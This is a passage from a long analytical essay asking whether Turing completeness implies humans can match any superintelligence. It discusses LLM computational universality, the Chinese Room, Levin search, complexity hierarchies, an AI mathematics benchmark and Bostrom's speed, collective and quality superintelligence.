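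Language models, which are AI systems that produce text one piece at a time, are a more interesting case because some of them seem intelligent. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a model that can read only a limited amount of text at once is a finite automaton. He connected one of Google's models, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory, so that the model corresponded to Turing's clerk and the memory to the clerk's paper. He then wrote prompts that made the model simulate Neary and Woods's fifteen-state machine. On each cycle, the model received the rule for the current state and the symbol on the current square, and replied with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. There are at most thirty combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could confirm that the simulation was exact by checking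 a short list of replies. He also kept the software between the model and its memory too simple to be universal by itself.

Later work needed no separate memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) and *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), by Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, the model's own output serves as the tape. The model reads two symbols at the front of a string, adds one or two to the end, and moves along by one. The 2024 version needed 2,027 rules and the 2026 version 1,857. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt that got Meta's Llama 4 to follow every rule correctly.

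They then did the same with untrained models, whose internal connections had random strengths. Because these models couldn't follow instructions in English, they trained a codebook to translate the symbols into inputs for which the random model happened to give the right outputs. This worked for several designs, provided the model was big enough. Any universal machine needs somebody to supply the program in a code it can use. That is a reply to critics who might attribute much of the result to the codebook, since the researchers had fitted it to the very rules they wanted the model to follow.

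Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many proofs of Turing completeness let the model's reading window or numerical precision grow with the input, so they describe a series of ever larger models rather than any one model. Whether a system built on a single fixed model is Turing-complete depends on how it handles text that outgrows the window. If it replaces older text with a summary of fixed length, as some commercial products do, it can perform only the computations that a fixed amount of memory allows. By the same reasoning, a clerk who keeps condensing his notes to one page is still a finite automaton, however much paper he uses. Other ways of managing the text do make the system Turing-complete. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a transformer, the design behind most language models, isn't Turing-complete if its precision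 is fixed and finite, but that an agent combining such transformers with a memory can be.

These results are awkward for premise 3. Rule 110 can compute as wide a range of functions as anything can, and nobody thinks it is as intelligent as a person. A defender could reply that the premise is about agents, and that a row of digits isn't an agent, but language models raise the same problem. With suitable arrangements for memory, a trained model can compute the same range of functions as an untrained one, yet the trained model can answer questions about history while the untrained one produces gibberish. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds no computational power but does add "programmability", which is how easily somebody can get the system to do what they want. If premise 3 were true, training a model, which can cost a company a hundred million dollars or more, would make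 it no more intelligent.

The best reply is that universality is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. Mikolov and colleagues give a reason to think it is necessary. If a finite automaton has to repeat any sequence it is given, it may pass a test that resembles its stored examples, but it will fail on a long enough sequence, just as it fails on brackets nested deeply enough. This explains why reaching universality might have been an important event in human history.

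But the reply requires giving up premise 3. If intelligence needs something besides universality, then two universal minds might have very different amounts of it, and nothing in computability theory suggests that humans have the maximum. A defender can still say that all differences above the threshold are differences of degree, but then a mathematician differs from Rule 110 only in degree, and a difference of degree can be as large as superintelligence would require.

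### Are humans general intelligences at all?

Yampolskiy denies even that humans are general. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. Humans would therefore not be general if some agent could learn even one task that no human can. He offers as examples several tasks that AI programs could already do, including estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. To find more, he suggests estimating how quickly an average person learns and looking for tasks that would take them longer than 120 years to learn.

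He also borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun says that if somebody shuffled them at random, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well, although the shuffled signal would contain the same information.

None of this refutes premise 1, because Yampolskiy counts a task as impossible if humans can't learn it *efficiently* and without a computer. The weak claim allows unlimited time and paper. Someone who had both could write down the retinal photograph as a grid of numbers and work through the program's arithmetic by hand, and could unshuffle LeCun's fibres using a list of a million entries. A task that takes 500 years fails the 120-year test, but a Turing machine has no time limit. Yampolskiy and the proponents mean different things by "can", and his meaning is closer to what most people have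 in mind when they ask what a rival mind can do.

His claims about AI are less convincing. He says that a true artificial general intelligence could learn anything learnable and would therefore be a superintelligence. But if general agents must learn everything efficiently, the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet relied on, suggests that there may be no general agents. Yampolskiy thinks that an AI could escape the theorem by keeping many algorithms and choosing between them, but a procedure for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem covers it too. (Real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones, so the theorem doesn't show that an AI couldn't beat us at everything we care about.)

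LeCun's view that nothing is fully general led to a public argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are "extremely general". He called them "approximate Turing Machines" that could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, our finite memory, time and attention let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

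Both sides can be right, since Hassabis is describing what brains could do with unlimited time and memory, and his critics are describing what they can do within their actual limits. But any finite mind can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a typical rule that gives a yes or no answer to each possible string of 300 bits takes 2^300 bits to write out. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no AI could handle most of these rules either. Chess is better evidence that another mind could handle a larger fraction of problems than ours can. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest human player ever. LeCun attributes this to our lacking the speed and memory to search through enough moves, and proponents of the equivalence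 argument have conceded from the start that minds can differ in speed and memory.

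## Is running a program the same as understanding or discovering it?

The weak claim implies that a clerk following a complete table of rules for a superior chemist's mind would eventually design the same new medicine as the chemist. But he might have no idea why the medicine works, and he would have the table only because somebody gave it to him. Both points matter to the argument that we are as intelligent as that mind because we can simulate it.

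### Who understands what the clerk writes?

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against the view that a computer with the right program would literally understand things. He imagined himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to work out which characters to pass back. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what any of them mean. *The Giant File Room* (2019), a blog post, recasts him as a clerk in a very large file room who gets his requests through an air tube, which makes him even more like Turing's clerk.

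Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The usual response, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the files, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. There would be no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply think his head would then contain two minds, one of which understands Chinese.

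The National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) called Searle's thought experiment something of a historical curiosity, though one whose unstated assumptions were still alive. Critics of the equivalence argument use it without having to settle whether computers can think, because Searle and his opponents agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. A person who emulates a superior mind by hand is in the same position. If Searle is right, nothing in the room understands the new medicine. If the systems reply is right, the emulated chemist understands it, but the clerk is the chemist's hardware and doesn't need to understand chemistry any more than a neuron does.

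One critic objected to Egan in an online discussion that even if a human had the millions or billions of years needed to emulate a superintelligence step by step, the Chinese Room would have the understanding, not the human. Egan's "we" can therefore mean either the human alone or the whole system that includes the human.

This objection is slightly unfair to Egan. He imagined aliens telling us what they know while we take notes, so we would be using the notebook to learn, not as a Turing machine's tape. The clerk could also write a question on the tape asking the emulated chemist to explain the medicine to a beginner. But he would then have to learn from the answer, exactly as he would from a real alien, and the emulation would only have given him a teacher. The objection shows that Turing completeness gives Egan less support than he thought, though he could still be right about what we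 could learn.

### Linear algebra and the chimpanzee

Another critic pointed out that some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal machine even though nobody can teach them linear algebra, the mathematics of systems of simple equations. For example, if two coffees and a tea cost £8, and one coffee and one tea cost £5, subtracting the second order from the first gives £3 for a coffee, which leaves £2 for a tea. Someone with a list of instructions can carry out these steps without knowing what they are for.

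Now suppose that two coffees and a tea cost £8, while four coffees and two teas cost £16. Doubling the first order and subtracting the second gives 0 = 0. A person who understands the subject sees that the second order is the first one doubled, so it adds no information, and a coffee and a tea could cost £3 and £2, £2 and £4, or many other pairs of prices. The rule-follower reaches 0 = 0 correctly but doesn't know how to interpret it.

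A longer list of instructions would cover this case, and a complete program would cover every case. But someone using the program still might not notice that a new problem about traffic or animal feed was a linear algebra problem. The critic thought that other minds could have ideas that all humans lack, just as these people lack linear algebra, but admitted to having no example, since any human who could give one would already have the idea.

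This is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Nobody has given these students unlimited time and a perfect teacher, and Deutsch would blame their software. But the example makes it hard to believe that anyone who can run a universal machine can thereby understand whatever the machine computes.

The same critic had little doubt that, given infinite time and paper, somebody could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain. The chimpanzee would have to follow only thirty rules, which are enough for a universal machine, and the trainer would supply the description of the brain. The chimpanzee would then write down whatever the simulated human said about Shakespeare or income tax. If being able to emulate a mind made you its equal, this chimpanzee would be our equal, and there would have been no leap in intelligence from apes to humans.

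Most proponents of the equivalence argument believe that there was such a leap. They can deny that a chimpanzee could learn the clerical work, as Casares presumably would, since he thinks humans are the only Turing-complete species. But then their case against superintelligence depends on whether apes can learn it. Otherwise they must say that the leap consisted of something besides the ability to emulate. Another mind might then have more of that than we do, which is the problem Rule 110 raised.

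### Learning a long proof in pieces

Defenders of Egan's view reply that humans don't have to stop at emulation. We learn difficult things a piece at a time and compress what we have learned, which leaves room for the next piece. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on what the word means, and Searle relied on clear cases rather than a definition. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* objects that his thought experiment uses a series of unexplained terms, including "converse". As a rough test, someone who understands an idea can say what would change if part of it were different, and can apply it to a problem they haven't seen before.

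In *Re: PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, an early online message, Yudkowsky discussed a man with no visual cortex, who can't picture anything or even remember what it was like to see. Yudkowsky thought the man could comprehend an Escher picture, "but only intellectually", by working through the constraints that the picture imposes. One of M. C. Escher's prints shows a staircase that runs around the four sides of a roof and seems to climb all the way. The man can learn that the first corner is lower than the second, the second lower than the third, the third lower than the fourth, and the fourth lower than the first. No set of heights fits all four statements, so he knows that nobody could build the staircase. He also knows that reversing any one of the statements would make them consistent.

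This seems to support Egan. The man misses the experience of seeing the picture, but he can follow all the reasoning. Yudkowsky also suggested that superintelligences might casually invent things that a human with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to comprehend even distantly, much as someone might trace the visual cortex neuron by neuron. The staircase is easier to follow because it reduces to four short statements, and as far as anyone knows the visual cortex doesn't reduce to anything so brief.

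Egan's defenders expect other minds' ideas to be more like the staircase. They argue that anyone who can reliably get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, even if she can keep only a few equations in her head, because paper extends her attention span as well as her memory.

If each line of a 10,000-line proof follows from earlier lines by a simple rule, a careful reader who spends a minute on each line could check it in about a month of full-time work. She would then know that the theorem is true, but not necessarily why. If somebody asked her why line 312 introduces a strange number, she might be able to say only that line 8,000 uses it.

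She can get further if she can group the lines in sevens and replace each group with a single statement. Repeating this reduces 10,000 lines to 1,429 statements, then 205, then 30, and finally 5. She can think about all five together and unpack any of them when she needs the detail. Rule and Piantadosi's chunks work the same way, as does ordinary mathematical writing, where an author proves a minor result once and then uses it without repeating the proof. A reader who gets down to the five statements has a good claim to understand the theorem, and it is hard to see how else a human could understand a long proof.

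But grouping works only if each group has a short summary that keeps everything the rest of the proof needs. Suppose the plan depends on fifty numbers that all constrain one another. The reader can confirm by arithmetic that the numbers work, but she can't settle seven of them separately and replace them with a summary. If somebody alters one of the theorem's assumptions, she can find the lines that fail by rechecking each one, but to repair the proof she must search for fifty new numbers. A mind that could hold fifty interacting quantities at once might see which ones to change.

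Somebody might later invent a concept that reduces the fifty numbers to three, and she could then understand the plan. Mathematics has often advanced this way. But computability theory doesn't guarantee that such a concept exists, or that humans will find it if it does.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes. Each step is trivial, and nobody knows a deeper reason why the division fails at 7,825. There may not be one, in which case a superintelligence would have to work through the cases too and might not understand the proof any better than we do.

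The same point weakens part of Yampolskiy's case, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that advanced AIs will make decisions no human can understand. He borrows an argument from data compression. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every n-bit string without losing information. Some decisions may therefore have no accurate explanation simpler than a full copy of the system that made them. But Yampolskiy accepts that another AI would have the same trouble with the explanation, so the argument gives us no reason to expect a mind that can understand decisions humans can't.

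He also argues that a mind with a limited number of possible states can never fully understand a mind with many more. This would follow if understanding something meant storing a copy of it. But anyone who has read the six rules of the add-one machine understands how it treats every binary number, and there are infinitely many of those.

Yampolskiy is more persuasive about working memory. He imagines an AI that approves or rejects mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred weights would explain a decision accurately, but the explanation would be useless. One that cites only the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight also contributed and might have changed the result. Somebody could convert the system into a huge tree of "if" statements, but that would only make it "human-readable not human-understandable".

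A layered explanation might avoid this choice by grouping the facts into income, debts and repayment history and letting the applicant look inside each group. That works if the calculation divides along those lines. If all hundred facts interact, the applicant is in the same position as the reader with the fifty numbers. Yampolskiy contrasts human short-term memory, which holds about seven items, with that of a machine that could hold a trillion. He concludes that people and superintelligent machines are different classes of automata in practice, even if they are the same in theory, given infinite time. He therefore accepts something close to the weak claim but thinks it makes no practical difference.

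### Finding the program

In all these examples, someone else has already produced the program or the proof. A universal machine runs whatever program it receives, but an intelligent agent often has to find the program first. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on neuroscience and AI, makes this distinction by defining a universal learning machine as a general computer with a universal learning algorithm added, and Turing completeness provides only the computer.

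A proponent might answer that a universal machine can find any program by trying them all. One reader of Egan's remarks said that he could never have come up with the ideas in Egan's fiction, even with years to think. Another replied that the first reader still could, by emulating Egan's brain neuron by neuron or by running every possible program until one produced the ideas.

He could, in the sense that the search would end. But suppose the program he wants is only 100 bits long, about as much information as twelve characters of text. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, candidates of that length. A machine that tested 10^18 of them every second would take about 40,000 years to test them all. Even the fastest supercomputers would be slower, because they do roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and a real test would take many operations. Each extra bit doubles the time, so searching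 for a 150-bit program would take more than three billion times the age of the universe.

Running the candidates one after another wouldn't even work, because the searcher would get stuck on the first program that never stops, and no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance. Levin search, published by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin in 1973, avoids this by running the programs in rounds and giving shorter ones more time. In round *k*, it runs every program of length *l*, up to *k* bits, for 2^(*k*−*l*) steps and checks whether any has produced a solution. In round 10, for instance, an 8-bit program gets 4 steps and a 3-bit program gets 128. In round 11, each gets twice as many.

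Suppose some program of length *l* can solve the problem and verify its answer in *t* steps. It succeeds in the first round that allows it at least *t* steps. If no complete program is the beginning of another, round *k* takes at most 2^*k* steps. The successful round therefore takes fewer than 2 × 2^*l* × *t* steps, and all the earlier rounds together also take fewer than that, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^*l* × *t* steps.

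The factor 4 × 2^*l* depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so computer scientists call it a constant. If a fast program for factoring enormous numbers exists, Levin search is already as fast, apart from the constant, even though nobody has discovered that program. Theorists therefore call Levin search optimal for problems whose answers are easy to check. But for a 100-bit program the constant is about 5 × 10^30, so a calculation that takes the right program one second could take Levin search more than 10^23 years.

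Levin search would fit on a page of code. If differences in speed don't count as differences in intelligence, then neither von Neumann nor a superintelligence could be more intelligent than that short program at solving problems with checkable answers. Hardly anybody would accept that, because we normally call whatever makes the constant smaller insight. Suppose a chemist knows enough to fix sixty of the hundred bits in advance, leaving 2^40 candidates, or about a trillion. The machine that needed 40,000 years can test them in about a millionth of a second. Another mind's hunches could be better than the chemist's by a similar margin.

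The search also needs a quick, reliable test of each answer. We can check the factors of a number by multiplying them together, but a new medicine needs a clinical trial, which is far too slow to run on every candidate. Someone who ran every program to find Egan's ideas would need good literary judgement to recognize them among an immense amount of nonsense.

### From computing to explaining

Deutsch would reject the comparison with blind search. Drawing largely on the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that people find explanations by starting with a problem and the theories they already have, guessing at something better, and criticising the guess. Criticism eliminates most bad ideas long before anyone does an experiment.

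This is a good answer to the arithmetic. Suppose a 100-bit idea consists of ten parts of ten bits each, and critics can check each part separately. Each part has 1,024 possibilities, so a thinker needs at most 10,240 guesses instead of about 10^30. The advantage disappears if critics can judge only the finished idea, as with a combination lock that gives no sign of which digits are right. Much of science falls between these two cases.

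But by giving up enumeration, Deutsch also gives up the guarantee that blind search would eventually reach every program. Conjecture is fast because it skips nearly everything, and the method can't ensure that it won't skip the explanation we need. A universal computer only has to run the programs it is given, but a universal explainer would have to come up with the explanations itself, so Deutsch still needs his rule about unexplained limits.

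Critics also ask why the ability to explain should be all or nothing. A mind might produce good explanations in many areas and none in others. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes how numeral systems became universal when a small set of digits, whose value depended on their position, could express any number. One critic points out that a system that can write every whole number can't necessarily write fractions, and that mathematicians have kept extending the idea of number ever since. Human thought could cover an unlimited range of explanations and still leave some out, just as the whole numbers go on forever without including a half.

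Deutsch's supporters reply that people invented the notation for fractions when they needed it. Our ancestors on the African savannah couldn't have built a nuclear reactor, but their descendants built one after creating a great deal of new knowledge, which dolphins and border collies have not done. This record is the best evidence for explanatory universality, but a record of problems humans have solved can't include any that we are unable to solve. We might also have a blind spot. A supporter could answer that a blind spot would leave traces, such as experimental results that no theory predicts. But scientists can know for centuries that something needs an explanation without finding one.

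One critic objects that Deutsch stretches the idea of what humans can do by including whatever we might one day build machines to do for us. By that standard, the critic says, slime mould would get credit for a nuclear power station if its distant descendants evolved into engineers. The objection is fair if the machine does the understanding, because its builders would then be much like the clerk. It is less fair if people add the machinery to their own brains, as Deutsch proposes, since someone who takes a drug that improves her memory and then learns quantum mechanics has learned it herself. There is no obvious point at which added parts stop being aids to a human mind and become a different mind. But if following an idea required an extra brain the size of a planet, we would learn very little about what humans can understand from its owner's success.

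## How much can time, resources and implementation matter?

Differences in time, resources and implementation are measurable and enormous, but they count as minor under the equivalence argument. By that argument, a brain the size of a planet would differ from ours only in its resources.

### A second of thought by hand

Suppose the clerk simulates a mind that uses about as much computation as a human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, estimated that amount in floating-point operations, which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions. He thinks 10^15 a second would more likely than not be enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software.

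Carlsmith's main method starts from the signals between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allows between 1 and 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which brings the total to between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, and he thinks learning probably fits within the same range. He puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 operations a second at under 10%.

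The table shows how long the clerk would take to simulate one second of thought if he did one operation a second.

| Operations in one second of thought | Time for the clerk |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 320,000 years |
| 10^15 | 32 million years |
| 10^17 | 3.2 billion years |
| 10^21 | 32 trillion years |

Carlsmith, who isn't a neuroscientist, stresses that the science is far from settled. He also points out that he is estimating how many operations would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. But even if a better design for the simulated mind eliminated 99.9% of the operations in the central estimate, the clerk would still need 32,000 years to simulate each second.

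In other ways, the table overestimates his speed. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a second. He would also have to store the numbers on paper. One number for each of 10^14 synapses, at 500 to a sheet, would fill 200 billion sheets, which would make a stack about 20,000 kilometres high. He would spend most of his time fetching pages.

Even if all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, they would take about 35 hours to simulate one second and about 340 years to simulate a day.

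The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found out how much time and resources matter when he tried to calculate the weather by hand. In 1922 he published a forecast of how the air pressure over part of Europe would change in six hours. It had taken him most of six weeks to calculate, and it was badly wrong. He estimated that 64,000 clerks could keep up with the weather around the world. A smaller team following the same rules could compute the same forecasts, but would finish them after the weather had happened.

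Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, that two systems running on very different hardware are not equivalent in real time. All universal computers are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time, but no real computer has either, and a delay can be fatal.

Kelly thinks superintelligence is largely a myth, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the limit of intelligence. Yet even he thinks Turing completeness can't establish that we are. But he goes too far when he infers that only something very like brain tissue could think very much as we do. A fast enough machine can imitate a quite different one in real time, as a modern laptop does when it runs software written for Egan's Amiga.

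*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits of AI, applies the same point to understanding. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist.

### A ladder with no top rung

In computability theory, all universal machines are equally powerful because there is no limit on how long they can run. Complexity theory deals with what machines can do with limited time or memory. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved what is now called the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that for any time limit, some problems cannot be solved within it but can be solved within a sufficiently longer one.

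The proof uses a task that no machine can always do correctly if it runs too quickly. The input is an *n*-symbol description of a machine. The task is to work out what that machine would do if it read its own description and ran for up to *n*² steps. The correct response is "no" if the machine would answer "yes" in that time, and "yes" if it would answer "no" or wouldn't finish.

Suppose a machine always completed this task within *n*² steps. Given its own description, it would finish in time, so the correct response would be the opposite of the one it gave. So no machine can do the task reliably within *n*² steps. But a universal machine can do it in roughly *n*³ steps by simulating the machine described in its input and reversing that machine's answer.

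The task is artificial, but the theorem also has consequences for more familiar ones. If chess is played on larger and larger boards with more and more pieces, the number of steps needed to decide who can force a win grows exponentially, whatever method a player uses.

The theorem concerns how quickly the work grows as problems get larger. It doesn't rank minds directly, because a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than ours faces the same growth. But it removes the reason for expecting a ceiling on intelligence, which in Aaronson's analogy was that nothing computes more than a Turing machine. When time is limited, enough extra time always makes more problems solvable.

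How much a mind gains depends on the problem. The table shows what happens when a machine becomes a million times faster.

| Steps needed for a problem of size *n* | Largest problem it can now solve in the same time |
|---|---|
| *n* | A million times larger |
| *n*² | A thousand times larger |
| *n*³ | A hundred times larger |
| 2^*n* | Larger by 20 |

The last row shows the same effect as the search with ten options at every step. Since 2^20 is about a million, a machine that could manage problems of size 50 can manage only size 70 when it can run a million times as many steps.

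The technologist Ramez Naam uses this kind of growth to argue against runaway self-improvement, in a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. Naam says that if designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes work proportional to *N*², an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.

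This calculation leaves out the work the team has already done. With an intelligence of 1, the team did 4 units of work to build an AI with an intelligence of 2. An AI that works twice as fast can do 8 units in the same time, and the square root of 8 is about 2.8, so its successor would be about 40% more intelligent. Later gains get smaller, and intelligence levels off at 4. Naam is right that intelligence doesn't grow without limit on his assumptions, but the process ends with an AI four times as intelligent as the team, on the same hardware.

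### Sorting a billion names

A system's implementation includes the method it uses. Suppose two identical computers each have to put a billion names in alphabetical order. The first searches the whole list for the alphabetically earliest name, moves it to a new list, and repeats this with the remaining names. The number of steps grows in proportion to *n*² and is about 10^18 for a billion names.

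The second computer uses merge sort. It sorts the names in pairs, then merges the pairs into sorted groups of four by repeatedly comparing the first remaining name in each pair and taking whichever comes earlier. It merges the fours into eights, the eights into sixteens, and so on. Each round handles every name about once, and 30 rounds are enough because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. The total is about *n* log *n*, or 3 × 10^10 steps.

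The second computer therefore takes about 30 million times fewer steps. At a billion steps a second, it finishes in 30 seconds, while the first takes 32 years. Even if the second computer ran a million times slower, it would still finish first, in about a year.

A computer can sort even faster if it knows something about the data. For example, if the items are six-digit numbers, it can sort them into ten piles by their last digit, gather up the piles in order, and repeat this for each digit to the left. It finishes after six rounds without comparing any two numbers. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives specialised sorting like this as one of several ways to escape a limit that applies only to general methods.

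Better methods have produced equally striking gains in practice. In a 2010 report, science advisers to the US president cited an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

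People often use "intelligence" to mean the ability to find a better method. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and two people are asked whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. One person tries arrangement after arrangement. The other notices that opposite corners are the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. On larger boards, the number of arrangements grows very quickly, but the argument about colours takes no longer.

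Both people will eventually give the right answer, and they have the same range in the sense of premise 3. They differ only in how they reach it, which the equivalence argument calls implementation, but this is the kind of difference that makes us call one of them cleverer. Setting implementation aside before comparing minds therefore removes much of what the comparison was supposed to be about, and makes it true by definition that no great difference in intelligence remains.

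Proponents can reply that a clever method is knowledge. Once somebody has explained the trick with the colours, anyone can use it, and merge sort takes less than a page to describe. This is a good reply when the method is short and teachable. But some people and programs are much better than others at finding methods that nobody has taught them, and calling those methods knowledge doesn't remove the difference in ability. Some methods are also very long. The best chess programs now judge positions with neural networks that contain millions of numbers, and a person who knew all those numbers still couldn't use them in a tournament.

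Better methods can also solve problems that seem hopeless. Deutsch is right that some versions of the travelling salesman problem would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have found the shortest possible route through a set of 85,900 cities. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, so the solvers can't have tried them all. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

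These successes don't refute the theory. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast method solves every case of the travelling salesman problem. This follows from the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. In the forum discussion *What To Do*, prompted by a 2011 blog post by the mathematician John Baez, one participant objected that an AI trying to improve its own software would run into this barrier.

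Another participant replied that a solution close to the best one would usually be good enough for an AI. Someone responded that for some problems, getting close is as hard as getting the exact answer, but conceded that real problems have regularities that the worst cases lack, so an AI might rarely meet the hard ones. Aaronson, in a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, observes that P ≠ NP would limit humans and machines alike, so to defeat us, robots would only need rules of thumb that were better than ours, even if imperfect.

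### Five models with the same budget

A recent test gave different systems a fixed budget. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, released a set of 68 open mathematical problems posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still unsolved. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

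In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

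One of the two concerned how many different primes divide the sums you get when you take *n* whole numbers and add every pair. Erdős thought that even the smallest possible count must eventually outgrow any fixed multiple of log *n*, and Astra proved it in 16 hours for $247. It also disproved a conjecture about infinite networks in 15 hours for $218.

The budgets weren't quite equal at first. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a third solution that cost $405. The remaining budget shown to Astra was also wrong, which may have affected how it worked.

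Two successes out of 68 are very few. If all five models were equally good and two successes fell among their attempts at random, both would go to the same model about one time in five. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better, and even weaker evidence of how the other four compare.

The repeat attempts are much stronger evidence. Astra solved the problem about networks in all six attempts and the one about primes in all four, never spending more than $271. If each of the four other models had even a 50% chance of solving each of these problems, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance that all of them would fail at both. The repeats didn't all use the same settings, but it is hard to believe that the models were equally likely to solve these two problems.

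The test also measures more than mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could have a correct idea but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean. The test also holds money constant rather than computation, because $300 buys more operations from some models than from others.

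Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who thinks implementation is unimportant. With enough external memory, each of these models could simulate any of the others, so they are equally intelligent under premise 3. But with the same amount of money, one of them reliably succeeded on these two problems and the others failed.

Spending more money helped Astra only a little. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all their attempts, about eleven times the cost of the official run, and Astra solved three more problems. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems solved none. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October 2026, many of them from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions came from outside the controlled test, so they don't affect the comparison, but they show that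 many problems Astra couldn't solve could be solved.

### A century of thought in four days

Even if implementation didn't matter and other minds could be superior only in speed and numbers, those advantages might be enough for a large jump in capability. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours would do a century of thinking in about 3.7 days.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

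If the equivalence argument succeeded, it would rule out only quality superintelligence. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence of any of these kinds could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Speed or numbers might therefore be enough to produce a quality superintelligence, if one is possible.

A commenter in *What To Do* replied to Egan that we could be extremely confident that no mind could be qualitatively superior to ours and still not rule out an explosion in what AI can do. AIs could still be millions of times faster than humans, multiply quickly, and coordinate better than people ever have. Copying a trained AI would also save the time needed to train another, and every copy could be as good in each field as the best existing person or machine. The commenter pointed out that economic growth changed enormously during the Industrial Revolution even though human brains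 didn't. Another participant noted that Egan's fiction sometimes includes civilisations that others can't reach because they run at such different speeds.

Copying matters because each human scientist takes about twenty-five years to produce. A thousand copies of one AI scientist, each running at 10,000 times human speed, would do ten million researcher-years of work every year, slightly more than the world's roughly nine million full-time researchers do.

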